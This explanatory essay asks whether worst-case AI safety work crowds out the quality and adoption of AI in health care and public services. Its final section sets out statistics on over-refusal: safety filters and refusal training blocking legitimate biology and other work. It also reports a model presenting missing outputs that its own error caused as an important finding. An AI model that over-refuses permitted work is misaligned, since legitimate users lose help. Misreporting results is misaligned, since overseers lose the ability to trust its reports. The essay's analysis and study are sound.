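# Worst-case AI safety and the adoption of AI in health care and public services

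## What safety, quality and adoption mean in this dispute

Worst-case AI safety is work meant to prevent AI catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a chatbot's help or an AI system that people can no longer control. The leading AI companies and several governments have teams for it. Some people in those companies, in government and in medicine object that this work draws attention, money and staff away from making AI good at useful jobs and getting it into hospitals and public offices, and that the delay harms patients and citizens. Others reply that hospitals and agencies will not rely on AI until somebody has shown it is safe. The two sides often mean different things by "safety", and sometimes by "adoption".

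Chest X-ray software in English hospitals shows the difficulty. The software analyses each image soon after the radiographer takes it, marks possible signs of lung cancer and moves suspicious images up the queue for a human reader. One regional network of hospitals signed a contract for such a tool in March 2024, but its hospitals only began using it on patients between September and December. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), followed this network and nine others in an NHS England programme covering 66 trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. By November 2024 the tools were in use in 24 of the 66 trusts. By July 2026 they were in use in 64, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026).

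A patient who had an X-ray in that first network in the summer of 2024 got the old service, although the contract for the new one was already in force. Before the new service began, staff connected the software to their image systems, filled in data-protection and patient-safety forms, ran tests and trained their colleagues. None of this work concerned bioweapons or runaway AI. If worst-case safety work delayed the tool at all, it did so indirectly and much earlier, by drawing engineers or money away from medical products.

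### Two kinds of safety

Much of the work to prevent catastrophe takes place inside the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from the company that makes the Claude models, is a typical example. It covers harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it lists capabilities that call for extra protection. One is the ability to significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Another is the ability of a widely trusted AI system to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. To guard against weapons misuse, Anthropic screens requests and answers with programs called classifiers, exempts trusted users, rewards outsiders who find ways round the filters, and protects the model itself from theft.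 The company handles other harms under separate policies.

Governments do some of this work too. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives priority to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight. The Institute's staff test models before and after release and share what they find with developers and ministers. They also test for crimes that fall well short of catastrophe, with one question about how to embezzle from an employer without getting caught.

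Everyday safety means preventing ordinary harm to the people an AI tool serves, such as a missed tumour or a wrongly refused benefit. The people responsible for it, and the rules they follow, are different from those in worst-case safety. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices, including software that counts as one. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two further sets of duties. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT to keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and care organisations that deploy the system. Thousands of clinical safety officers now work under these standards, but every focus group NHS England held on them in 2025 listed the governance of AI among the gaps. In a benefits office or a tax authority,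 the agency itself is mainly responsible for preventing harm, with auditors, ombudsmen and courts as further checks.

One researcher checks whether a chatbot will explain how to culture a pathogen, while a safety officer checks whether an X-ray tool misses small tumours. They work for different employers and look for different failures. Cutting one job does not give the other person more time.

### Where quality comes in

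Quality is how well a tool does its job under real conditions, and in medicine it is hard to separate from everyday safety. Software that recommends the wrong dose does its job badly and endangers the patient. British institutions treat the two almost as one. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the regulator's task as ensuring that products "work and are acceptably safe". The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) puts "Accuracy (and safety)" on a single line in its table of things to evaluate.

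The overlap is not complete, because a tool can be safe without being very useful. If an X-ray tool ranks images correctly in a department that already reports them quickly, it does no harm but brings little benefit. The evaluators in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) expected smaller benefits in such departments.

Help with a bioweapon is a different kind of problem, because a model that gives an attacker working instructions has done what the user asked, and a better model would do more harm. No study of diagnostic accuracy would reveal this danger, and a hospital could do nothing about it. The X-ray tool doesn't pose this danger, because it only takes an image and returns a score and some marks on the picture.

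Products built on general-purpose models complicate this distinction. A hospital assistant that runs on a large language model inherits the developer's safeguards, so a filter against bioweapons may block a microbiologist's legitimate question (over-refusal). For the hospital, a measure meant to prevent catastrophe has then caused a quality problem. Anthropic places the risk of sabotage mainly inside AI companies for now, but expects that it may later apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings. An agency using such systems would then also have to consider worst-case safety, in addition to wrongly denied claims.

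### From model to routine use

An essay on AI as "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University distinguishes four stages that discussions of AI progress often conflate. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. For a hospital, the stages are a model, a product, a purchase and routine use. When the argument is about what patients lose by waiting, adoption has to mean routine use, because patients can benefit from a product only once staff use it in their care.

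Progress can stop at any of these stages. A better model doesn't improve the reading of chest X-rays until a company has built a device around it and tested the device on images. The tests may also mislead. Epic, which makes hospital record software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the model was relying partly on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. That information isn't available when a prediction would be useful.

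A sound product may still fail to sell. Sixteen suppliers bid for the chest-imaging contracts that Ramsay and colleagues studied, and two won them. Adoption can also be reversed. According to the Nuffield Trust interview, one trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

Electric power followed a similar course. Factory owners had access to it for nearly forty years before it showed up in productivity statistics, and the gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines. This history is not a basis for predicting how long AI will take, and AI methods have moved much faster than dynamos did, but it suggests that some of the delay may lie in the organizations adopting the technology. If a tool is held up by contracting or by the hospital's computer systems, an AI company will not get it to patients any sooner by doubling its spending on medical models.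 Removing the hospital's paperwork would not help either if the tool did not work.

### The steps to a hospital ward

In Britain, a tool that counts as a medical device needs a UKCA mark, or until 30 June 2028 the European CE mark, before the NHS can use it. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that regulatory approval does not necessarily mean that a tool is clinically effective or worth its cost in a particular hospital. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* (2026) reports that many makers declare their own software to be in the lowest risk class, and that software which only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check falls outside the device rules. Because such products get little or no regulatory review, hospitals have to rely mostly on their own checks.

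Before they buy AI, the College wants hospitals to define the problem and ask whether AI is the right answer to it. In the chest-imaging networks, panels of radiologists, radiographers and IT specialists wrote a specification and scored the bids. Each network received between four and nine. Some panel members told Ramsay and colleagues that they lacked the confidence to distinguish between AI bids.

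Local approval has two main parts. A data protection assessment traces where patients' information will go. A clinical safety review lists how the tool could hurt someone, such as a false alarm that leads to unnecessary scans or a missed abnormality that delays a diagnosis, and records what staff will do about each. Every trust in the programme had its own procedure and forms, and some committees rarely met.

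Engineers meanwhile connect the tool to the radiology information system, which holds requests and reports, and to the archive that stores the images. Trusts run different versions of both systems, so engineers often had to start again at the next hospital.

Before the tool goes live, the College recommends a period in "shadow mode", in which the software runs on real patients' images but the clinicians treating those patients do not see the results. Staff can then count how often it raises false alarms among their own patients, a figure that manufacturers do not normally supply because it depends on how common each condition is locally. They can also run it on old X-rays of people who turned out to have lung cancer, to check whether it finds cancers that human readers missed or overlooks any they found.

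Part of the training teaches staff to make their own reading before they open the AI's, because people who see the AI's answer first may rely on it too much (automation bias). This can be awkward to enforce. At one site, the image system had no individual access controls, so the hospital could not limit the AI results to trained staff and kept a training log instead.

The next stage is use, which includes monitoring after release. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives step-by-step guidance on this monitoring. The evaluators the Nuffield Trust interviewed were surprised at how poorly equipped many NHS trusts were to measure what their tools did.

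A good share of the steps in this sequence are there for everyday safety: the regulator's mark, the safety review, shadow mode and much of the training. But agreeing contracts and connecting computer systems would take time even in a hospital that ignored safety.

### The steps in a public agency

A public agency that wants software to sort benefit claims or flag suspected fraud follows much the same order, but in Britain and the United States no regulator first clears the software for sale, as one does with medical devices. The European Union comes closer, since its AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including those that help decide who is eligible for public benefits.

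Elsewhere the agency does most of the checking itself. Officials typically have to confirm that the law lets them use the tool for the intended decision, run a tender, assess privacy and cybersecurity, and connect the software to their case records. They can test it on past claims, or run it alongside caseworkers who do not see its output, which is equivalent to shadow mode. Caseworkers then need training, and claimants need a way to challenge the result. This last requirement has no exact equivalent on a hospital ward, because refusing a claim is a legal act and the official may have to give reasons that are hard to get from a complex model.

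Perhaps for related reasons, organisations that make decisions about individuals have tended to stay with simple tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on a list of about fifty uses of prediction in such decisions, including scores for criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The essay attributes the lag largely to safety, because testers find it hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in use.

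### Three separate claims

"Safety is holding AI back" can mean at least three things, and the people at fault are different each time.

The objection to worst-case safety can mean that it takes money and staff, in AI companies and governments, away from quality and adoption. Evidence for this would have to show that the people now working on bioweapon filters, or the money that pays them, would otherwise have gone into something like a better diagnostic model. They might equally have gone into a better coding assistant, in which case patients have lost little.

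It can also mean that safeguards block useful work. This complaint concerns models already on the market, and it does not depend on whether engineers were taken from other projects. A company could build a filter without moving anyone off a medical project, and the filter could still block pharmacologists' requests. Exempting trusted users, as Anthropic does, would help the pharmacologists but would not address the complaint about staffing.

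It can also mean that institutions are too cautious. Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor who chairs the commission that the MHRA set up to advise on AI, comes close to this view in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* (2025). He calls delay a potential harm to patients and argues that failing to innovate can endanger them as much as failing to regulate. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay favours regulating high-stakes uses, but it also treats as credible the worry that existing rules may lead to "runaway bureaucracy". The caution at issue is that of regulators, hospitals and agencies, so the X-ray tool would still need a safety review in every trust even if AI companies stopped all their work on catastrophic risks.

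Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false, and each calls for a different remedy. Only excessive caution could directly explain the months between contract and first use in 2024, and only the part that staff did not spend on wiring and training. Moving researchers from bioweapon tests to medical imaging would not have made any committee meet sooner.

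## The argument that worst-case safety crowds out quality and adoption

The complaint that worst-case safety takes money and staff from more useful work is an argument about crowding out, which means that one activity shrinks because another takes what it would have had. The argument needs four premises:

1. Attention, money and skilled people are limited, so what one kind of AI work gets, another goes without.
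2. Worst-case safety takes a large share of them.
3. Without worst-case safety, that share would have gone to quality and adoption.
4. When quality and adoption get less, patients and citizens wait longer for the benefits of AI.

The size of the share matters a lot. If one in a hundred of an AI company's engineers worked on worst-case safety, this might crowd out some other work without making a noticeable difference to patients. And even if all four premises hold, worst-case safety work could still be worth doing, depending on how likely the catastrophes are and how much the work does to prevent them.

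Few people who make this case in public spell out every step. Some mean instead that talk of catastrophe frightens people out of investing in AI or using it. That would reduce total funding for AI rather than change how it is divided, and it could happen even if safety teams cost nothing.

### Jensen Huang and the car that works as advertised

The best-known advocate of this argument is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies rely on. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, Huang recalled that two years earlier people had wanted to slow the industry down. Companies pressed on and, according to Huang, solved "grounding" (tying a model's answers to sources), reasoning and research, which made AI better at doing what people ask. He compared AI to cars, saying that the first part of a car's safety is that it works as advertised, and that the worry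 about somebody using it as a missile comes after that (transcribed in Zuhair, *NVIDIA's CEO Says You Shouldn't Talk Bad About AI*).

This is right for the chest X-ray software in English hospitals, where quality and everyday safety largely coincide. The comparison is less useful for deliberate misuse, since a car that runs perfectly can still be used as a weapon. Huang spoke only of the "first part" of safety, which leaves room for a second part. He did not say how much effort that second part deserves, which is what the dispute over crowding out is about.

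Huang also argued that fear discourages investment. With 90% of the messaging about the end of the world, he said, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. The 90% was a figure of speech. TechSpot reported both this remark and Huang's concession that it would be "too simplistic" to dismiss either the hopeful or the fearful view entirely.

The tone was harder by July 2026, when Huang, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and said scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He wanted policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and warned that an overreaction in Washington could slow adoption.

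In the January interview Huang described chief executives who ask governments for more regulation as "deeply conflicted", and in the July interview said that some companies hope for "regulations to their advantage". Huang named nobody, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both pressed Washington to take the risks of the most advanced systems seriously, and other critics have suggested that this could entrench the two companies' position. In September Huang made a similar accusation about computer security, suggesting that the industry was stirring up fear because it had products to launch.

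Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* points out that Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia can sell more chips if AI grows and governments restrict it less. Nvidia and Anthropic had already clashed in May 2025 over limits on exporting chips to China. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist about technology. The motives on both sides are a reason to look for independent evidence. The accusation itself concerns lobbying, and a company could lobby for self-serving rules without taking engineers off a medical product.

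There is little sign of the investor flight that Huang fears. When he complained about the damage, Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world, even though prominent people had been warning of extinction for three years. Fear might still affect more cautious buyers, such as hospitals, but then it matters what they are afraid of.

### Vance's speech and the AI Action Plan

The American government made a similar argument in 2025. That February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he calls the usual response to new technology "too self-conscious, too risk averse" and lists health care among the fields that AI would transform. He argued that restricting development now would unfairly benefit the companies already in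 the lead and paralyse a promising technology. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his claim that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion piece, records Vance's caveat that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Vance was criticizing regulation, and his examples of burdensome rules included the European Union's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which covers online content. Neither law deals with AI catastrophes, so although a small firm that pays lawyers to comply with data protection rules bears a real cost, that cost does not come from worst-case safety.

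The White House published its AI Action Plan that July, with more than 90 recommendations. The passage quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *White House releases AI Action Plan, looks to speed adoption in healthcare* attributes slow adoption in health care to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The plan proposed a "try-first" culture in response. According to ASHE, an American association for people who run hospital buildings and equipment, the plan also called for national standards in health care and other sectors, and for pilots in regulatory sandboxes, where organisations try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

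The plan's diagnosis does not fit the crowding-out argument well. Missing standards for managing risk reflect too little everyday safety work, and they leave hospitals with too little basis for deciding whether to trust a tool. Complex regulation is a more familiar complaint, but it concerns institutions. Distrust is the only listed problem that talk of catastrophe could plausibly worsen, though a doctor may also distrust a tool because an earlier one kept raising false alarms.

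### The version from inside hospitals

Some of the people who build AI for hospitals argue that slow adoption leads to deaths. In *Healthcare's Slow AI Adoption and Safety Mindset Are Costing Lives*, Wernz, lead data scientist at the American hospital group Sentara Health, describes committees that hold up tools with rigid validation and hospitals that keep running algorithms offline "for testing" long after the algorithms have proved their value. He wants hospitals to ask whether a tool is better than current care instead of whether it is flawless. He ends with the slogan "speed is safety", arguing that people are dying because hospitals have not used AI.

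Wernz supports this with an estimate that medical errors contribute to more than 250,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers all kinds of errors, and he does not estimate how many AI would prevent. His first example of what AI can do is detecting sepsis early, which Epic's tool did so badly in hospitals. A committee that asked for further checks on that tool would have helped its patients. Wernz is asking for the use of proven tools, so the example doesn't refute him, but it shows how much his argument depends on the quality of the proof.

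Nothing in his account concerns bioweapons or loss of control. His proposed remedies are training for staff, executives with the authority and budget to deploy AI, a clear path from pilot to routine use, and regulation that continues after approval. Alastair Denniston's warning about delay is also about medical regulation. The health version of the argument may show that hospitals are too careful, but it does not support the premise that worst-case safety takes a large share of attention or resources.

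### Narayanan and Kapoor on drastic measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed objection, which concerns policy, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology." They argue that if AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, drastic measures designed to contain a superintelligence will make things much worse.

Their main example is nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that limit how many organisations can obtain powerful AI. These include licences to build or distribute advanced models and bans on releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone could then download and run). Fewer suppliers means less competition and more concentrated power. It also means many applications run on the same model, so one flaw exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.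 If a restricted model leaks anyway, a society that relied on the restriction has few other protections. A hospital would have fewer suppliers to choose from and would share a weakness with every other hospital that bought from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the essay that nonproliferation draws attention away from defences further downstream. Against bioterrorism, these include controls on dangerous materials and equipment, which work whether or not the attacker used AI. They also find that safety research concentrates on what models could do and neglects how attackers actually use them. In both cases the neglected work is itself safety work, so this crowding out differs from the kind Huang describes.

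"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that wide release of models, which would help society cope with normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared. It calls this tension inescapable, so it starts with measures that help in either case, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It also calls for more funding for research into risks, with a larger share for the questions it considers neglected. Someone could accept its whole case against licensing and still think that AI companies should keep testing whether their models can help people develop weapons. The paper supports the crowding-out argument only for safety measures that restrict who may build or use AI.

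### Critics who want the attention for present harms

Long before Huang's interviews, people with different aims had made the same charge. They worried about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and objected that talk of extinction drew attention from harms AI was already causing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such narratives "not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper replying to the editorial, notes that existential risk was by then under discussion at the White House and in Downing Street.

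These critics and Huang want opposite things from attention shifted away from worst-case risks. The editorial asked for action to contain present risks, which for a hospital or a benefits office could mean more checks before it uses AI, while Huang wants fewer obstacles. They also disagree about how fear affects investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the present-harms argument in premises, one of which is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Huang believes it scares investment off. The paper's simpler explanation for the boom is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and that concern about existential risk grew as a result. If that is correct, talk of existential risk did not cause the investment, and it evidently did not prevent it.

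### Whether one worry displaces another

Researchers have tested the present-harms version of the argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

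Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

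If worry about extinction displaces worry about bias or misinformation, people who read the headlines about existential risk should give immediate harms lower ratings. The table gives the changes that Hoes and Gilardi found in that group. The last column shows whether each result remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses, since some would appear significant by chance.

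| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
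| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the May experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In February, the headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm as well. In every group of the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

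This is good evidence about what people think just after reading some headlines, but little evidence about budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, therefore leaves open whether existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The published tests of distraction are also about harms, so they don't show whether frightening headlines make a doctor less willing to use AI, which is what Huang would need to know.

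Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument himself, welcomed the study and said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing individual opinion from the coalitions that lobby on policy. He thought the evidence had gone against the argument in both cases, because campaigners on catastrophe and on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, even while avoiding working together. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of public argument about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

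Funding followed a similar pattern in 2023. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were also more frequent after that spring's extinction warnings than before them. The AI Safety Summit in Britain is a counterexample, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

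This evidence covers a single year, and foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so it could have missed a slower effect. It also concerns campaigners, who do not build diagnostic software. It suggests that total attention to AI can grow, with several causes gaining at once, but engineers have a limited number of working hours. The LessWrong essay that quotes Narayanan argues that worries about AI usually reinforce each other, but acknowledges that people with a fixed pool of resources have to choose.

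### How much worst-case safety takes

The crowding-out argument depends mostly on what share of their staff, spending and computing power AI companies give to worst-case safety. There seem to be no public figures for this. Without them, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the share is large, and people who call it excessive are judging by how often they hear about the subject.

Published research gives a partial substitute. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. The rest covered engineering problems and cybersecurity, and about two thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a practical way to reduce some risk. Since every paper in the sample was about safety, extinction must make up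 an even smaller share of AI research as a whole.

The review probably understates worst-case safety work in companies, because a bioweapons test run before a model's release may never become a journal article, and because extinction is a narrower subject than catastrophe. Even so, extinction may well be much more prominent in public debate than in safety work. Kasirzadeh complains that speeches, hearings and opinion pieces have increasingly treated AI safety as a matter of extinction, and that this "crowds out complementary research approaches" and sidelines engineers who are fixing today's unreliable systems. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, though, Kasirzadeh is worried about crowding out other safety research, and her proposals include mandatory security testing and incident reporting, which Huang might not count as progress.

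The argument also depends on where safety staff would go if their jobs were cut. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, Axios reported. Someone who believes that, and who took a job to prevent it, may not move to hospital software if the job disappears. They might leave the industry or do the same work at a university. Security engineers and specialists in training models could transfer more easily, and a company that cut its safety budget could spend the money on anything. The premise that these resources would otherwise have gone to quality and adoption is probably true of only some staff, and nobody has counted how many.

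Government attention is easier to observe. The American administration that published the AI Action Plan made adoption central to its policy, regardless of warnings from researchers at AI companies.

### Whether quality lags, and whether safety is the cause

Tests of AI on ordinary work give some support to Huang's claim that performance comes first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to hand its employees' jobs to AI models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

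The leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and a person has to find and correct the mistakes. The paper says this may help explain why AI's economic effects trail so far behind its test scores. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard.

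So quality does lag behind what an employer would accept, but the failures that Hong and colleagues describe look like poor judgement. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart with too much information. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. Hong and colleagues do not list refusals among the problems, as one would expect, because tasks such as designing a chart have little in common with making a weapon.

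Worst-case safety work could still have reduced quality less visibly, by occupying engineers who would otherwise have taught the models better judgement. A comparison between companies shows little sign of this. Anthropic does a great deal of work on catastrophic risk, and its model still shared the lead in October. This evidence is weak, because the companies also differ in money, chips and staff, and Anthropic might have scored even higher without its safety work. But if such work greatly reduced quality, a company that does so much of it would be unlikely to share first place.

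Quality has also improved. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects when the index was introduced in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. One of the two organisations behind the index is the Center for AI Safety, which also published the 2023 statement that made extinction from AI front-page news, so people who worry about catastrophe helped build a measure of quality that the rest of the industry uses. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often new models produce work that a paying client would accept.

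None of these tasks took place in a hospital or a benefits office, where mistakes do more harm and adoption takes more steps. Epoch dropped one simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. A small research group can start using a model as soon as it is good enough, but the English hospitals could not start using their X-ray tool right away, even after signing the contract.

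## When AI companies' safeguards block useful work

Blocked requests are easier to observe than the medical tools engineers would have built if they hadn't spent their time on worst-case safety. A pharmacologist who asks a model about a toxin, for example, may get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. This is the most direct way that work to prevent catastrophes can harm patients, and AI companies now publish some figures on how often it happens.

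### How a safeguard works

An AI company can train the model itself to refuse. During training, people or other AI models grade its answers, with high marks for declining a dangerous request and low marks for declining a harmless one. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the whole model, and engineers cannot adjust it precisely afterwards.

The company can also screen requests and answers with a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that scores how closely they resemble forbidden material. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the exchange or hands it to another model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff build the company's biology classifier by writing rules about what to allow and what to block, developing training examples from those rules, and training the classifier on them.

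Honest and malicious requests can look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks requests therefore stops more attackers but also more scientists. A better classifier misses fewer attackers and blocks fewer scientists, but it cannot distinguish between two people who type the same words unless the company knows who is asking.

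Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic adds a safety margin, so its filter also blocks material the company considers very likely harmless, in case an attacker has disguised a dangerous task as ordinary research.

### Why most blocked requests are honest

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious and that a filter wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 honest ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are malicious, and the filter stops about 10,000 honest ones. Even if it catches all the malicious requests, it stops about 100 honest requests for each malicious one, and about 200 if it catches only half.

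In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *f* the share of honest requests the filter stops and *d* the share of malicious ones it catches, the filter stops *f*(1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*) honest requests for each malicious one it catches. Because *p* is so small, even a very accurate filter stops mostly honest requests. To stop only one honest request per attacker in this example, the false alarm rate *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

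A filter that blocks 100 honest users for every attacker it stops still does more good than harm if helping one attacker is, on average, more than 100 times as bad as blocking one honest user. That is plausible for biological weapons, even if most would-be attackers would fail anyway, but much less obvious for questions about illegal drugs. Blocking an honest user also does little harm if a slightly weaker model answers instead.

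An average false alarm rate doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 requests overall. If all of those requests concern biology, and biology makes up 1 in 100 requests, the filter blocks 1 in 10 biology requests. A biologist would be blocked several times a day by a filter that most users would never notice.

### Measured rates of over-refusal

Early chatbots often refused harmless questions because of a single alarming word. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions of this kind, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

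The leading models now block useful work far less. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for harmless requests on sensitive subjects and for harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model on its own and again in the Claude app, where the model also receives a system prompt containing the company's standing instructions on how to behave.

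| Model | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, in the app | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests, which is the same trade-off as moving a filter's threshold. However, Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in all four columns, so one model can make fewer errors of both kinds than another.

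These tests leave out the filters, which probably cause most of the blocking. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement, made when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. Filters therefore triggered a switch in up to one session in twenty. That figure is several times higher than any in the table, although they are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

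Filters can be much more precise when the forbidden category is narrow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier Anthropic filter aimed at chemical, biological and similar weapons, which raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused about 1 request in 2,000. Fable's biology filter stopped far more because Anthropic had defined the forbidden category so broadly.

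### One model, two sets of safeguards

In spring 2026 Anthropic considered its most capable model too disruptive for general release and gave only a handful of organisations access to it. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company did this by offering one model in two forms, Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, which has looser filters and is only for approved organisations. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November.

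At first, Fable's filter blocked almost all questions about biology. When it blocked a question, a weaker model called Opus answered instead. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better filter would delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which says the filters affected roughly 5% of ordinary queries and argues that the practical alternative was to get Opus every time.

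The argument works well for programmers, who got a better model for most tasks. Biologists got almost nothing new in June, but they lost nothing, because Opus was still available. So the harm to biologists, and to patients who wanted help with their lab results, was a delay in getting the better model.

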